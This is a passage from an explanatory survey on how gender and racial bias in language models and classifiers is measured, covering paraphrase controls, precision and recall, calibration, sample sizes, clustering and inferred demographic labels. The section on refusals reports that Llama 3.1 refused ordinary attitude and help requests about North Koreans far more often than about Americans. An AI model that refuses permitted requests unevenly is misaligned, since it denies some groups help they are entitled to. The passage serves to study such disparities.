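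Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that running the same text again is not a sufficient control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. In a second experiment, they changed the gender or writing style in descriptions of patients and gave them to two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect of the change exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

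The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the gender edit does. On a question about whether patients could manage their condition at home, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict and could hide a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording, not as evidence that gender has no effect.

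Their finding about length also raises a doubt about Counter-GAP, because some of the extra inconsistency across genders may come from changing more words. The same-gender versions differ only in their names, while the gender-swapped versions also differ in pronouns and words such as "lady". Xie and colleagues checked whether the swapped versions were harder and found that accuracy on them was within 0.6 points of accuracy on the original gender. But that check compares average accuracy, so new mistakes in some passages could cancel out improvements in others.

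The control may also remove some real bias. SpanBERT-base was inconsistent in 12.2% of feminine pairs and 10.0% of masculine ones. If the model handles women's names less consistently than men's, users would experience that as a disparity, but ΔI subtracts it as noise.

### Precision and recall can point in opposite directions

Two standard formulas gave opposite results for Orgad and Belinkov's occupation classifier. Balancing its test set changed the correlation between precision gaps and women's share of an occupation from positive to negative, but the same correlation for recall gaps barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75. On the balanced data, the same predictions therefore favour women in female-dominated occupations when scored by recall, but men when scored by precision.

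Suppose a program recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses. It also mislabels as nurses 5% of the 5,000 women and 1% of the 5,000 men in other jobs.

| Nurses in the test set | Recall, women | Recall, men | Precision, women | Precision, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 women, 100 men | 90% | 70% | 76% | 58% |
| 500 women, 500 men | 90% | 70% | 64% | 88% |

Recall is the share of actual nurses whom the program recognises, so it doesn't depend on how many nurses there are. Precision does, because it also counts the people whom the program wrongly calls nurses. In the first test set, the program makes this mistake about 250 women and 50 men. The mistakes lower precision more for men, because the program correctly recognises only 70 male nurses, compared with 810 female nurses. With equal numbers of male and female nurses, it recognises 350 men and 450 women, and the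 same mistakes lower precision more for women.

In both test sets, the program is more likely to label women as nurses than men. This gives women higher recall and, when the numbers of women and men are equal, lower precision. Which gap matters depends on the use. A hiring program with lower recall for women would overlook a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Orgad and Belinkov therefore suggest that developers of such a program may care more about recall than about false positives.

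Another of their measures compares how reliable the program's labels are for women and for men, and its result depended heavily on how they balanced the test set. Repeating some biographies lowered the measured bias from 1.94 to 0.74, while discarding some instead raised it to 9.15. Discarding probably left too few people in some occupations for a stable estimate.

Most researchers would not have noticed such disagreements. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers, mainly on methods for reducing gender bias. All but two used at most three measures of how gender affected performance on a real task, and the papers typically gave no reason for their choice.

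### What the top answer leaves out

Accuracy, recall and mismatch rates use only the system's final answer. Suppose a system gives "the physician" a probability of 0.95 when the pronoun is "he" and 0.55 when it is "she", and the physician is the right answer both times. Accuracy shows no gap, although the system came close to getting "she" wrong.

Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, measure such differences directly. They define coreference confidence as

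*probability of the correct occupation − probability of the other occupation*

which is 0.90 for "he" and 0.10 for "she" in the example, if the two probabilities add up to one. They added 25 descriptions, such as "young", "immigrant" and "transgender", to the sentences in WinoBias and calculated the average confidence for each combination of description and pronoun. For each attribute, such as age, the bias score is the highest of these averages minus the lowest. Across five language models, the scores reached 40% and exceeded 20% for seven of the ten attributes. The models were least confident about people with two disadvantages in jobs that went against the stereotype, such as transgender women in male-dominated occupations.

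This score averages over sentences before comparing groups, so opposite effects in different sentences can still cancel. It also tends to be larger for attributes with more groups. Age has four (young and old, each with "he" and "she") and race has eight. If the averages differed only by normally distributed noise, the expected distance between the highest and lowest would be about 2.1 standard deviations for four groups and 2.8 for eight. With 1,575 base sentences, that noise is probably small, but it could affect comparisons between attributes with similar scores.

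Confidence also fell when the added word was "White" or "cisgender". Arif Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on memorised text than on reasoning. The fall may also be a reaction to any unexpected adjective, and a control with words unrelated to identity would help separate the two explanations.

A model can also be more or less confident in its wrong answers. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mistral-8B, which was highly confident in its incorrect answers on a coreference test. Equalized odds, a common criterion that compares groups' error rates, did not detect this, but the paper's own score did, since it takes confidence into account.

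Scoring only a model's top answer can make a bias look smaller or larger than it does in the model's probabilities. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. A shift of that size would lower a probability from 50% to 38%, but the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that the shift didn't change the top answer. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

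Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, found that a bias grew when only the model's top answer was counted. He tested decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each option so that other software can act on the most probable one. One of them, clef-flash, had to guess who wrote children's phrases that contained no clue to gender. On average it gave "girl" a probability of 0.59 against "boy", but when its top answer was either of these, it was "girl" 89% of the time. The model slightly favoured "girl" for most phrases, and taking the top answer counted each of these slight preferences as a full choice of "girl".

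Havinga recommends interpreting a model's output the way it will be used in software. If an employer ranks applicants by probability, a shift too small to change any top answer can still move a woman down the list. If the software uses only the top answer, the share of changed answers matters more.

Some software acts only on answers the model is confident enough about, which also changes the score. Havinga tested the model granite-switch on questions from BBQ, a bias test. The questions describe two people but do not give enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "unknown". The model named a person in 347 of 570 questions about gender, and 76% of those answers followed the stereotype. Of the 212 answers that met the confidence threshold, 85% did. The number of stereotyped answers fell from roughly 264 to 180 while their share rose, so whether the threshold reduced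 the bias depends on which measure is used.

### Calibration depends on how the answers are grouped

*The Confidence Trap*, the 2026 calibration study, gives two opposite results for one model, Gemma-2-9B, on WinoBias. The model has to predict whether "he" or "she" belongs in a sentence. The calibration error is the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, calculated within groups of predictions with similar confidence.

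| Grouping of Gemma-2-9B's answers | Error, masculine | Error, feminine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the pronoun the model predicted | 0.438 | 0.156 |
| By the pronoun people chose | 0.067 | 0.895 |

The model looks worse for men in the first row and far worse for women in the second. A simple case explains most of this difference. Suppose people chose "he" for 50 sentences and "she" for 50, and a model predicts "he" every time with 95% confidence. It is right half the time, so grouping by prediction gives a masculine error of 0.45. Grouping by people's choices gives an error of 0.05 for the "he" sentences, where the model is always right, and 0.95 for the "she" sentences, where it is always wrong. The results for Gemma-2-9B are close to these numbers, which suggests that it predicted "he" too often and too confidently.

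Calibration has a more basic problem as a measure of fairness here, because the paper counts a prediction as correct if it matches the pronoun that people associated with the occupation. A model that always chose the stereotyped pronoun with complete confidence would have no calibration error for either gender. The paper cautions that a well-calibrated model can still be biased. Low calibration error therefore does not justify calling a model fair, even when the error is equal for women and men.

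### Answers that never get a score

Some systems fail to answer at all, and researchers have to decide whether to count those cases. Suppose a coreference system reads 100 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she", each of which has a right answer:

| | "He" | "She" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links the pronoun to someone | 95 | 60 |
| Links it to the right person | 76 | 54 |
| Accuracy when it makes a link | 80% | 90% |
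| Accuracy on all sentences | 76% | 54% |

The system looks 10 points better for women when unanswered sentences are excluded, but 22 points worse when they are included. Gautam and colleagues' procedure for separating inability from bias also starts by removing pairs in which the system links the pronoun to neither person, so it can't detect whether a system ignores some pronouns more often than others.

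On BBQ's unanswerable questions, "unknown" is the right answer, but combining it with the other answers in one score can still hide how stereotyped those other answers are. BBQ multiplies the share of questions in which a model names someone by a number for direction, which is 0 if half of those answers follow the stereotype and 1 if all do. In Havinga's tests, the model pplx named someone in 8% of questions, and 81% of those answers followed the stereotype. For the model Kev, the figures were 13% and 59%. Their scores were 0.05 and 0.02, both close to zero, although pplx followed the stereotype much more often when it named someone.

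Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied refusals such as "I can't assist with that request", which bias researchers often delete before scoring. They asked three models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts concerned attitudes, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person, and the other concerned actions, such as helping with housing. Only Llama 3.1 refused:

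| Llama 3.1's refusals | North Koreans | Americans | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Deleting the refusals removes this disparity from the results. Kashif and colleagues then put them back and scored all the responses with seven methods, including lists of biased or offensive words and language-model ratings. None detected the disparity. With refusals excluded, the average Bias-Lexicon word-list score on the attitude prompts was 2.16 times as high for responses about North Koreans as for responses about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. On the action prompts, the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.81. The group that Llama refused more often therefore appeared to receive better treatment.

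With another word list, HurtLex, including refusals raised the ratio on the attitude prompts from 0.79 to 1.18, so North Koreans instead of Americans appeared to be treated worse. Kashif and colleagues found that the new ratio seemed to reveal the disparity only by accident, because HurtLex includes the word "can" and the software split "can't" into "can" and "t". With "can" removed from the list, the ratio with refusals was 0.77.

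The language models that acted as judges could not have found the disparity because they evaluated one response at a time, and finding it requires comparing refusals across groups. Refusals were also easy to miss. Kashif and colleagues' first filter missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Leaving them out would have reduced the ratio on the action prompts from 1.76 to 1.15.

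They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias score for completed answers. They would also separately count answers that begin with a disclaimer about being an AI. On the attitude prompts, 28 of 160 completed answers about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans began this way. For coreference, the equivalent would be to report how often a system leaves "he", "she" and "they" unlinked, alongside its accuracy when it does link them.

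## How many examples a claim of bias needs

A system that is equally accurate on two kinds of sentence will still usually score a little better on one of them in any given test, just as a fair coin seldom gives exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses. Chance alone can produce a larger gap when the test has fewer sentences.

Suppose a system gets 75 of 100 pro-stereotypical sentences right and 70 of 100 anti-stereotypical ones. The gap is 5 points. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between a gap in a sample and the gap in the population, is

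*√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 6.3 points*

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about −7 to 17 points. With 1,000 sentences of each kind and the same accuracies, the interval would be about 1 to 9 points.

The 95% means that if researchers drew many fresh samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no gap, but they don't show that there is none. The interval from −7 to 17 also includes a gap of 15 points.

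The uncertainty also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST (2026), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a system always gives the same answers, its gap on WinoBias's 3,160 sentences is known exactly. A claim that the system is biased usually covers other sentences too, so it needs an interval. Many evaluations give none, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them.

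### Ethayarajh's interval

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposed a general way to put an interval around a bias score. It starts with a cost for each prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The groupwise disparity is the difference between two groups in expected cost:

*δ = average cost in group A − average cost in group B*

Each example contributes its loss divided by its group's share of the population, with a plus sign for group A and a minus sign for group B. If the groups are equally large, dividing by one half doubles the loss, so an error with a loss of 1 contributes +2 in group A and −2 in group B. With 100 examples from each group, 30 errors in A and 25 in B, the average contribution is (60 − 50) / 200, or 5 percentage points, which is the gap between the error rates.

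This makes the bias score an average of many bounded numbers. If the examples are independent, Bernstein's inequality limits how likely that average is to be far from the true value:

*Pr(|sample gap − true gap| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt² / (2σ² + 2mt/3))*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *σ²* is the variance of the contributions and *m* is the largest size a contribution can have, which is 2 in the example. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *t* gives a 95% interval of the sample gap plus or minus *t*. The interval narrows as *n* grows. It widens if one group is rare, because errors in that group get more weight. The 1.96 rule assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which may not be true in small samples. Bernstein's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but it gives wider intervals.

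Ethayarajh tested the method on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, using its ten genres of text as the groups and disagreement among human annotators as the cost. Even with samples of 100 examples, the 95% intervals always contained the true difference. This suggests that the intervals are safe to rely on but probably wider than necessary, since they should miss the true difference 5% of the time.

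### Three fairness criteria as differences in cost

The method also covers three common criteria for fair decisions. An invented bank shows how they differ:

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 40 | 40 |
| Would default | 50 | 50 |
| Would default, and the bank approves | 10 | 20 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate for both groups. The bank approves 50% of women and 60% of men, so it fails by 10 percentage points. In Ethayarajh's framework, each rejection counts as 1.

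Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticised demographic parity because a bank could meet it by approving qualified applicants from one group and the same share of unqualified ones from the other. One of the two alternatives they proposed, equal opportunity, requires the same approval rate in each group among people who would repay. The bank meets this requirement because it approves 80% of those people in both groups. The cost of each rejection is again 1, but only applicants who would repay count.

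Equalized odds requires equal approval rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default. The bank fails the second requirement because it approves 20% of the women who would default and 40% of the men who would. Ethayarajh's recipe would show no disparity at this bank because, as printed, it counts every error as 1 but still includes only people who would repay. Including everyone in a single score wouldn't fully solve this, because extra wrongful rejections of women could cancel out extra wrongful approvals of men. It is safer to calculate one disparity for people who would repay and another for people who would default. With a 97.5% interval for each, both intervals would be right at least 95% of the time.

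Hardt and colleagues deliberately ignored sampling error, arguing that researchers can estimate the few rates involved very accurately from samples. That may be true for a bank with millions of customers, but tests of coreference systems use far fewer examples.

### Where the figure of 11,903 comes from

Ethayarajh applied the method to a hypothetical coreference system that is 5 points more accurate on stereotypical sentences. The 95% interval excludes zero if

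*n > (2σ² + 2mδ̄/3) × 3.69 / δ̄²*

where *δ̄* is the measured gap and 3.69 comes from the 95% confidence level. With half the sentences of each kind, *m* is 2. Ethayarajh sets the variance to its largest possible value, 4, which gives

*(8 + 0.067) × 3.69 / 0.0025 ≈ 11,903 sentences*

The required dataset is about 3.8 times the size of WinoBias. With WinoBias's 3,160 sentences, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to support a claim of bias. Ethayarajh concludes that existing datasets are too small to identify bias conclusively "except in the most egregious cases".

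The required number of sentences depends heavily on the assumed variance. Each sentence contributes +2 or −2 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the variance can reach 4 only if the system gets every sentence wrong, in which case it would have no gap. If it gets 30% of sentences wrong, the variance is about 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the same formula requires about 3,600 sentences.

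Even this is too many for a test like WinoBias. The formula treats the type of each sentence as if a coin toss had decided it, so part of the variance comes from the chance of drawing more sentences of one type. WinoBias has equal numbers by design. One symptom of the problem is that counting correct answers instead of errors leaves the gap unchanged but raises the requirement from about 3,600 to about 8,400. The last column below removes the coin toss:

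| Sentences the system gets wrong | Sentences required, Ethayarajh's formula | Sentences required, equal halves fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 11,903 | no gap possible |
| 50% | 5,990 | 3,040 |
| 30% | 3,630 | 2,570 |
| 10% | 1,270 | 1,150 |

The worst case in the last column is an error rate of around 50%, and even then WinoBias is just large enough to show a 5-point gap if its sentences are independent. Ethayarajh is right that a small gap on a small test proves little, but a balanced test requires far fewer than 11,903 sentences.

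A large dataset doesn't guarantee a precise result either. BUG has over 100,000 sentences, but the 6.0-point stereotype gap that Levy and colleagues found for SpanBERT comes from a human-checked subset with only 865 stereotypical and 420 anti-stereotypical sentences. If accuracy was near SpanBERT's overall 65% on both, the 1.96 rule gives an interval of about 0.4 to 11.6 points. SpanBERT probably has a gap, but its size is very uncertain.

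### Why pairs need fewer sentences

Comparing the "he" and "she" versions of each WinoBias sentence removes the variation in difficulty between sentences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for two models, A and B, that answer the same questions:

*variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B*

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to succeed on the same questions. The same formula applies to one system tested on two versions of each sentence.

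For a coreference test, the pairs in which the system gets both versions right or both wrong don't affect the gap. Let *b* be the share of pairs in which it gets only the pro-stereotypical version right, and *c* the share in which it gets only the anti-stereotypical one right. The gap is *b − c*, and the variance for each pair is *b + c − (b − c)²*. These three invented systems all have a 5-point gap and could all have a 30% error rate. The last column again uses Bernstein's inequality:

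| Only pro-stereotypical version right | Only anti-stereotypical version right | Pairs required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 190 |
| 8% | 3% | 370 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,670 |

Testing the second system takes about 740 sentences, compared with 2,570 if the researcher ignores the pairing. Using the pairing doesn't reduce the number of sentences needed for the third system, because its answers change so often in both directions.

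This helps explain how Zhao and colleagues could report significant gaps with WinoBias in 2018. They used an approximate randomisation test, which in its usual paired form randomly swaps the two results within each pair, repeats this many times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one. Most of the original gaps were also very large. Each came from roughly 790 sentences, for which Ethayarajh's strictest formula would require a gap of 19.6 points. Three of the six original gaps exceed that, if F1 is close to accuracy.

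A smaller gap can also be significant when a larger one isn't. For the statistical system, a gap of 1.9 points was significant and one of 3.6 points on different sentences was not, perhaps because the system's answers changed less often in the first case. The significant result may also be a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues made 22 such comparisons on the development half, and a 5% threshold produces about one false alarm in 20 comparisons where no real gap exists.

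Pairing also helps in tests of real language models. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with gender-swapped biographies, using one set of 4,472 and another of 1,724. Measures that compared each biography with its own altered version were significant on both sets, while measures that compared only overall results were significant only on the larger set.

All these calculations start from a gap that a researcher has already measured. Someone planning a test needs more examples, because a true gap of 5 points will come out below 5 about half the time. For the second system in the table, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 340 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, twice as many as the 1.96 rule requires for a measured gap of the same size.

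### When sentences are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each sentence, or each pair, provides separate evidence, but WinoBias's sentences overlap too much for that. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) gives the example of a farmer who knows an editor "because he is really famous" or "because he likes the book". Using "she" as well as "he" makes four sentences from one template. A strong association between farmers and men is likely to affect a system's answers on all four, along with the other sentences about farmers.

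Statisticians call such related examples a cluster. A standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to safety tests, gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative:

*effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

In this formula, *m* is the average number of examples in a cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between examples in the same cluster. If *ρ* is 0, every example counts in full, and if *ρ* is 1, each cluster counts as a single example.

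WinoBias has 1,580 pairs, and each of its 40 occupations is the right answer equally often, so there are about 40 pairs per occupation. If the results for pairs with the same occupation had a correlation of 0.05, the 1,580 pairs would provide as much information as about 540 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 325, which is too few for the second system in the table above. These correlations are only illustrations, but even a weak correlation can cancel most of the gain from pairing. The formula also ignores the further overlap created by the second occupation in each sentence.

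Miller measured the effect of grouped questions on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters (here, passages) next to the number of questions.

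A researcher can also avoid the problem by resampling whole clusters. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, edited the faces in 48 photographs to show ten combinations of race and gender. This gave them 480 images and 2,160 pairs for each question, such as who appears to earn more. To calculate intervals for their summary scores, they repeatedly resampled the original photographs, keeping all the edited versions of each one together. The intervals therefore reflect the uncertainty of a sample of 48 photographs rather than 2,160 independent pairs.

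Asking a model the same question many times creates clusters too. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collects 200 responses from each model for every description of a person and clusters the standard errors by description. More responses would show more precisely how the model reacts to those descriptions, but not how it would react to others.

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) uses a statistical model that lets the average score vary between templates and between words, but treats the effect of gender as the same in every template. If gender matters more in some templates than in others, as the rewording experiments suggest, the paper's intervals may still be too narrow. The study had only six templates to estimate that variation from.

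They also warn that a statistically significant gap may not be large, since a big enough sample makes even a trivial gap significant. When they reanalysed an earlier study of 104 nouns, the bias towards men was significant, but gender explained only 6% of the variation in scores. They treat a significant result as unbiased if gender explains less than 1% of the variation. That threshold is questionable, because the percentage also depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons, and a small shift may matter if it affects many people.

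Adding examples doesn't reduce an error that all of them share. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which language models act as judges. Ordinary standard errors, which ignored the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt, were 53% to 70% too small. As the sample grew, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often, because they narrowed around a result specific to one judge and one prompt.

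### Why many small groups look unequal

Researchers often compare more than two groups, such as every combination of race, gender and age, and summarise the differences in one number. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual summaries overstate the disparity, because chance makes some groups look better than they are and others worse, and the summaries include this noise in the disparity.

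If a model is 80% accurate for every one of 100 groups and is tested on 50 people from each, the accuracy measured in each group has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest and lowest of the 100 measurements will typically differ by about 28 points, even though the true accuracies are equal.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six summary measures of disparity they examined, including the difference between the best and worst groups, were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups only because the language groups are smaller.

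For the variance between groups, they give an exact relation:

*expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance*

In the example of 100 groups, the true variance is 0 and the sampling variance is 0.0032, so the measured variance will be about 0.0032. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance corrects this excess.

Calculating a confidence interval requires a second correction. The usual method, bootstrapping, repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the score. This resampling adds noise to what is already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract both. In simulations with real differences between equally large groups, 95% intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with one and 94.9% with both.

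One experiment used a model trained on US census records from 1994 to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model recognised appeared to differ significantly by race and by age. With both corrections, the intervals for these differences included zero. Some groups were tiny. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and only its high earners counted towards this measure.

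The corrected result shows only that the data could not settle whether the model worked equally well for everyone. Leaving out the small groups would make the summary more stable, but Lum and colleagues warn that it could further marginalise people who are already marginalised. A variance also doesn't show which group fares worst, so researchers still have to report each group's result with its own uncertainty interval.

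## Missing, inferred and omitted gender labels

Before researchers can compare two groups, they have to decide who belongs to each. A coreference test that compares only "he" with "she" leaves out people who use other pronouns. A bank or an employer may have no record of people's gender or race, so an auditor has to guess it or leave those people out.

### Words and people

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2021) separates several things that researchers call gender. Grammatical gender is a class of nouns that affects the form of other words in a sentence. Lexical gender is the gender a word itself implies, as "mother" implies a woman. The German *Mädchen* ("girl") is lexically female but grammatically neuter. A pronoun shows how a writer refers to someone, which may not match that person's own gender. Some men who perform in drag, for example, go by "she"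 on stage and "he" elsewhere. Readers also bring expectations about gender, and many will assume that a cousin who works as a librarian is a woman.

WinoBias and Winogender test how a system combines a pronoun with expectations about a job, so they are only indirect evidence about how it treats women. Researchers seldom distinguish gender in language from gender in society. Cao and Daumé III examined 150 papers on language processing that mention gender. Among the 18 coreference papers to which the distinction applied, only one made it, and 17 assumed that people are either male or female. Together, the labelling instructions for seven coreference datasets included 37 examples with "he" and nine with "she", but none with "they" for a specific person and none with newer pronouns (neopronouns) such as "ze" or "xe".

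Cao and Daumé III built a dataset called MAP to find out how much people rely on gender when they resolve pronouns. Its Wikipedia passages resemble GAP's, but the two candidate names can differ in gender. The researchers removed one kind of clue at a time, for example by changing "she" to "they", "Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt" to "M. Booth", or "sister" to "sibling". Online workers were significantly less accurate without gendered pronouns, and names also helped them. Five coreference systems showed much the same pattern but were less accurate throughout.

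Gender is a sensible clue in "Tom and Mary went to his house", but the systems also relied on it when it contradicted the grammar. Given a text in which Tom and Mary are at home and "Tom regards herself in the mirror", two systems linked "herself" to Mary, although it has to refer to Tom. Annotators who rely on names can make similar assumptions about gender, which then become part of the ground truth. The experiment may overstate how much people need gender clues, because a writer limited to "M. Booth" and "they" would probably have phrased the passage more clearly.

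A second dataset, GICoref, contains 95 documents by or about trans and non-binary people, including Wikipedia articles, magazine articles and fan fiction. The table shows each system's F1 and the share of pronouns it recognised as referring to something, whether or not it linked them correctly:

| System | F1 | "He" and "she" found | "They" found | Neopronouns found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
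| AI2 | 33.9 | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 33.6 | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
| Stanford, rule-based | 32.5 | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford, statistical | 34.3 | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
| Stanford, neural | 34.2 | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

The neural Stanford system's score fell from about 60 on a standard test set to 34.2 on fan fiction. Some of that drop may come from the many other differences between fan fiction and news. The comparison between pronouns is better evidence, because all of them come from the same documents. Two systems failed to detect any neopronouns, but comparing only "he" and "she" would have shown no problem. The figures for "they" include ordinary plurals, so they are weaker evidence that the systems can handle singular "they". In one sentence about a person "who uses they/them pronouns", the Hugging Face system linked "they" to an artwork. WinoPron's later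 results on "xe" show that newer systems had the same weakness with neopronouns.

Standard scores can also give little weight to such errors, so a developer who relies on one score could miss them. Cao and Daumé III changed every "she" to "he" in human translations from public test sets. BLEU, a common translation score based on overlapping words, fell by only 0.67% on average, and by about 3.1% on sentences that contained either pronoun.

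### Guessing who belongs to a group

Outside coreference, the people are real but their group is often unknown. American lenders, for example, may not require applicants for car loans or credit cards to state their race, although they must not discriminate by race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe how regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. For each race, the method multiplies two numbers from census data:

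*probability of the race given the surname × share of that race's population living in the area*

BISG then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. If the person's area is home to one in 1,000 members of A and three in 1,000 members of B, the products are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.2, and the probability that the person belongs to A falls from 60% to a third. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Regulators used BISG in a case that ended with a $98 million fine for a car-loan company.

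The usual proxy for gender is a first name. Cao and Daumé III took 104 non-binary people from Wikipedia and looked up their names in the list of gender counts that many coreference systems used. The list usually had no entry for the full name, so they used the first name instead. The list gave the right pronoun for half of the 36 people who used only "he" or only "she". For the 41 who used "they", it gave "he" 39% of the time, "she" 32% and "they" 5%. These people are not typical of the population, but an audit based on names would consistently put them in the wrong group.

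When the mistakes are random, they make a gap look smaller. Take an invented lender that approves 70% of men and 50% of women. It has 1,000 applicants of each sex, and software that guesses sex from names gets a random 10% of each group wrong. The applicants labelled as men are 900 men, 630 of them approved, and 100 women, 50 of them approved, for an approval rate of 68%. The rate for those labelled as women is 52%. The true gap of 20 points has become 16. In general,

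*measured gap = true gap × (pₘ + p_w − 1)*

where *pₘ* is the share of people labelled as men who are men, and *p_w* the share of people labelled as women who are women. Both are 0.9 here, so the gap shrinks by a fifth. The effect is stronger when one group is small. With 900 men and 100 women, the same error rate puts 90 men among the 180 people labelled as women, and the measured gap falls to about 10 points.

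### When the mistakes follow the outcome

The formula fails if mislabelled people are more or less likely to get loans than others in their real group. Chen and colleagues show this with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only the addresses labels everyone in the first neighbourhood A and everyone in the second B.

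The first two rows below are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the third is an invented variant. Each gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| High-income area, A / B approved | Low-income area, A / B approved | True gap | Gap from labels | Gap from weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 60% / 90% | 20% / 40% | −7 | 35 | 14 |

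In the first row, loan approval depends only on income. The 30 members of B in the high-income area all get loans, but the auditor counts them as A. The 30 members of A in the low-income area are all refused, and the auditor counts them as B. Both errors enlarge the measured gap. In the third row, B has the higher approval rate overall, but A's rate appears far higher under the inferred labels.

The last column uses Chen and colleagues' alternative, which counts everyone in the high-income area as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B, and the reverse in the low-income area. This gives the right answer if A and B have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood, as in the first row. If B has a higher approval rate than its neighbours from A, the weighted gap is too favourable to A, and if B has a lower rate, the weighted gap understates B's disadvantage. In the third row it still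 has the wrong sign.

Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. They compared the real gaps in approval with estimates based only on the racial make-up of each applicant's census area. Assigning each applicant to a single group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them.

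When the researchers raised the first method's threshold for classifying an applicant from an estimated probability of 0.5 to 0.9, the share left unclassified rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. The Black applicants who remained lived in areas with very few people of other races, where approval rates were lower. The lower threshold did better partly because two opposing errors happened to offset each other, so it might not do better elsewhere.

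An organisation can check its inference method on people whose group it knows. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Imperfect Inferences*, tested racial inference on Uber users who had reported their own demographics and agreed to share them for research. The study addresses a dispute over whether companies should infer race at all. Supporters say companies need the inferences to find and address discrimination. Sceptics point to the errors, question the racial categories and worry that companies will adjust an algorithm when the problem needs a more radical remedy.

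*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) notes that self-reports are often missing from health records, and that the missing ones are often not a random selection. A method that works for people who volunteer their race may therefore work less well for those who don't.

### A range instead of a single figure

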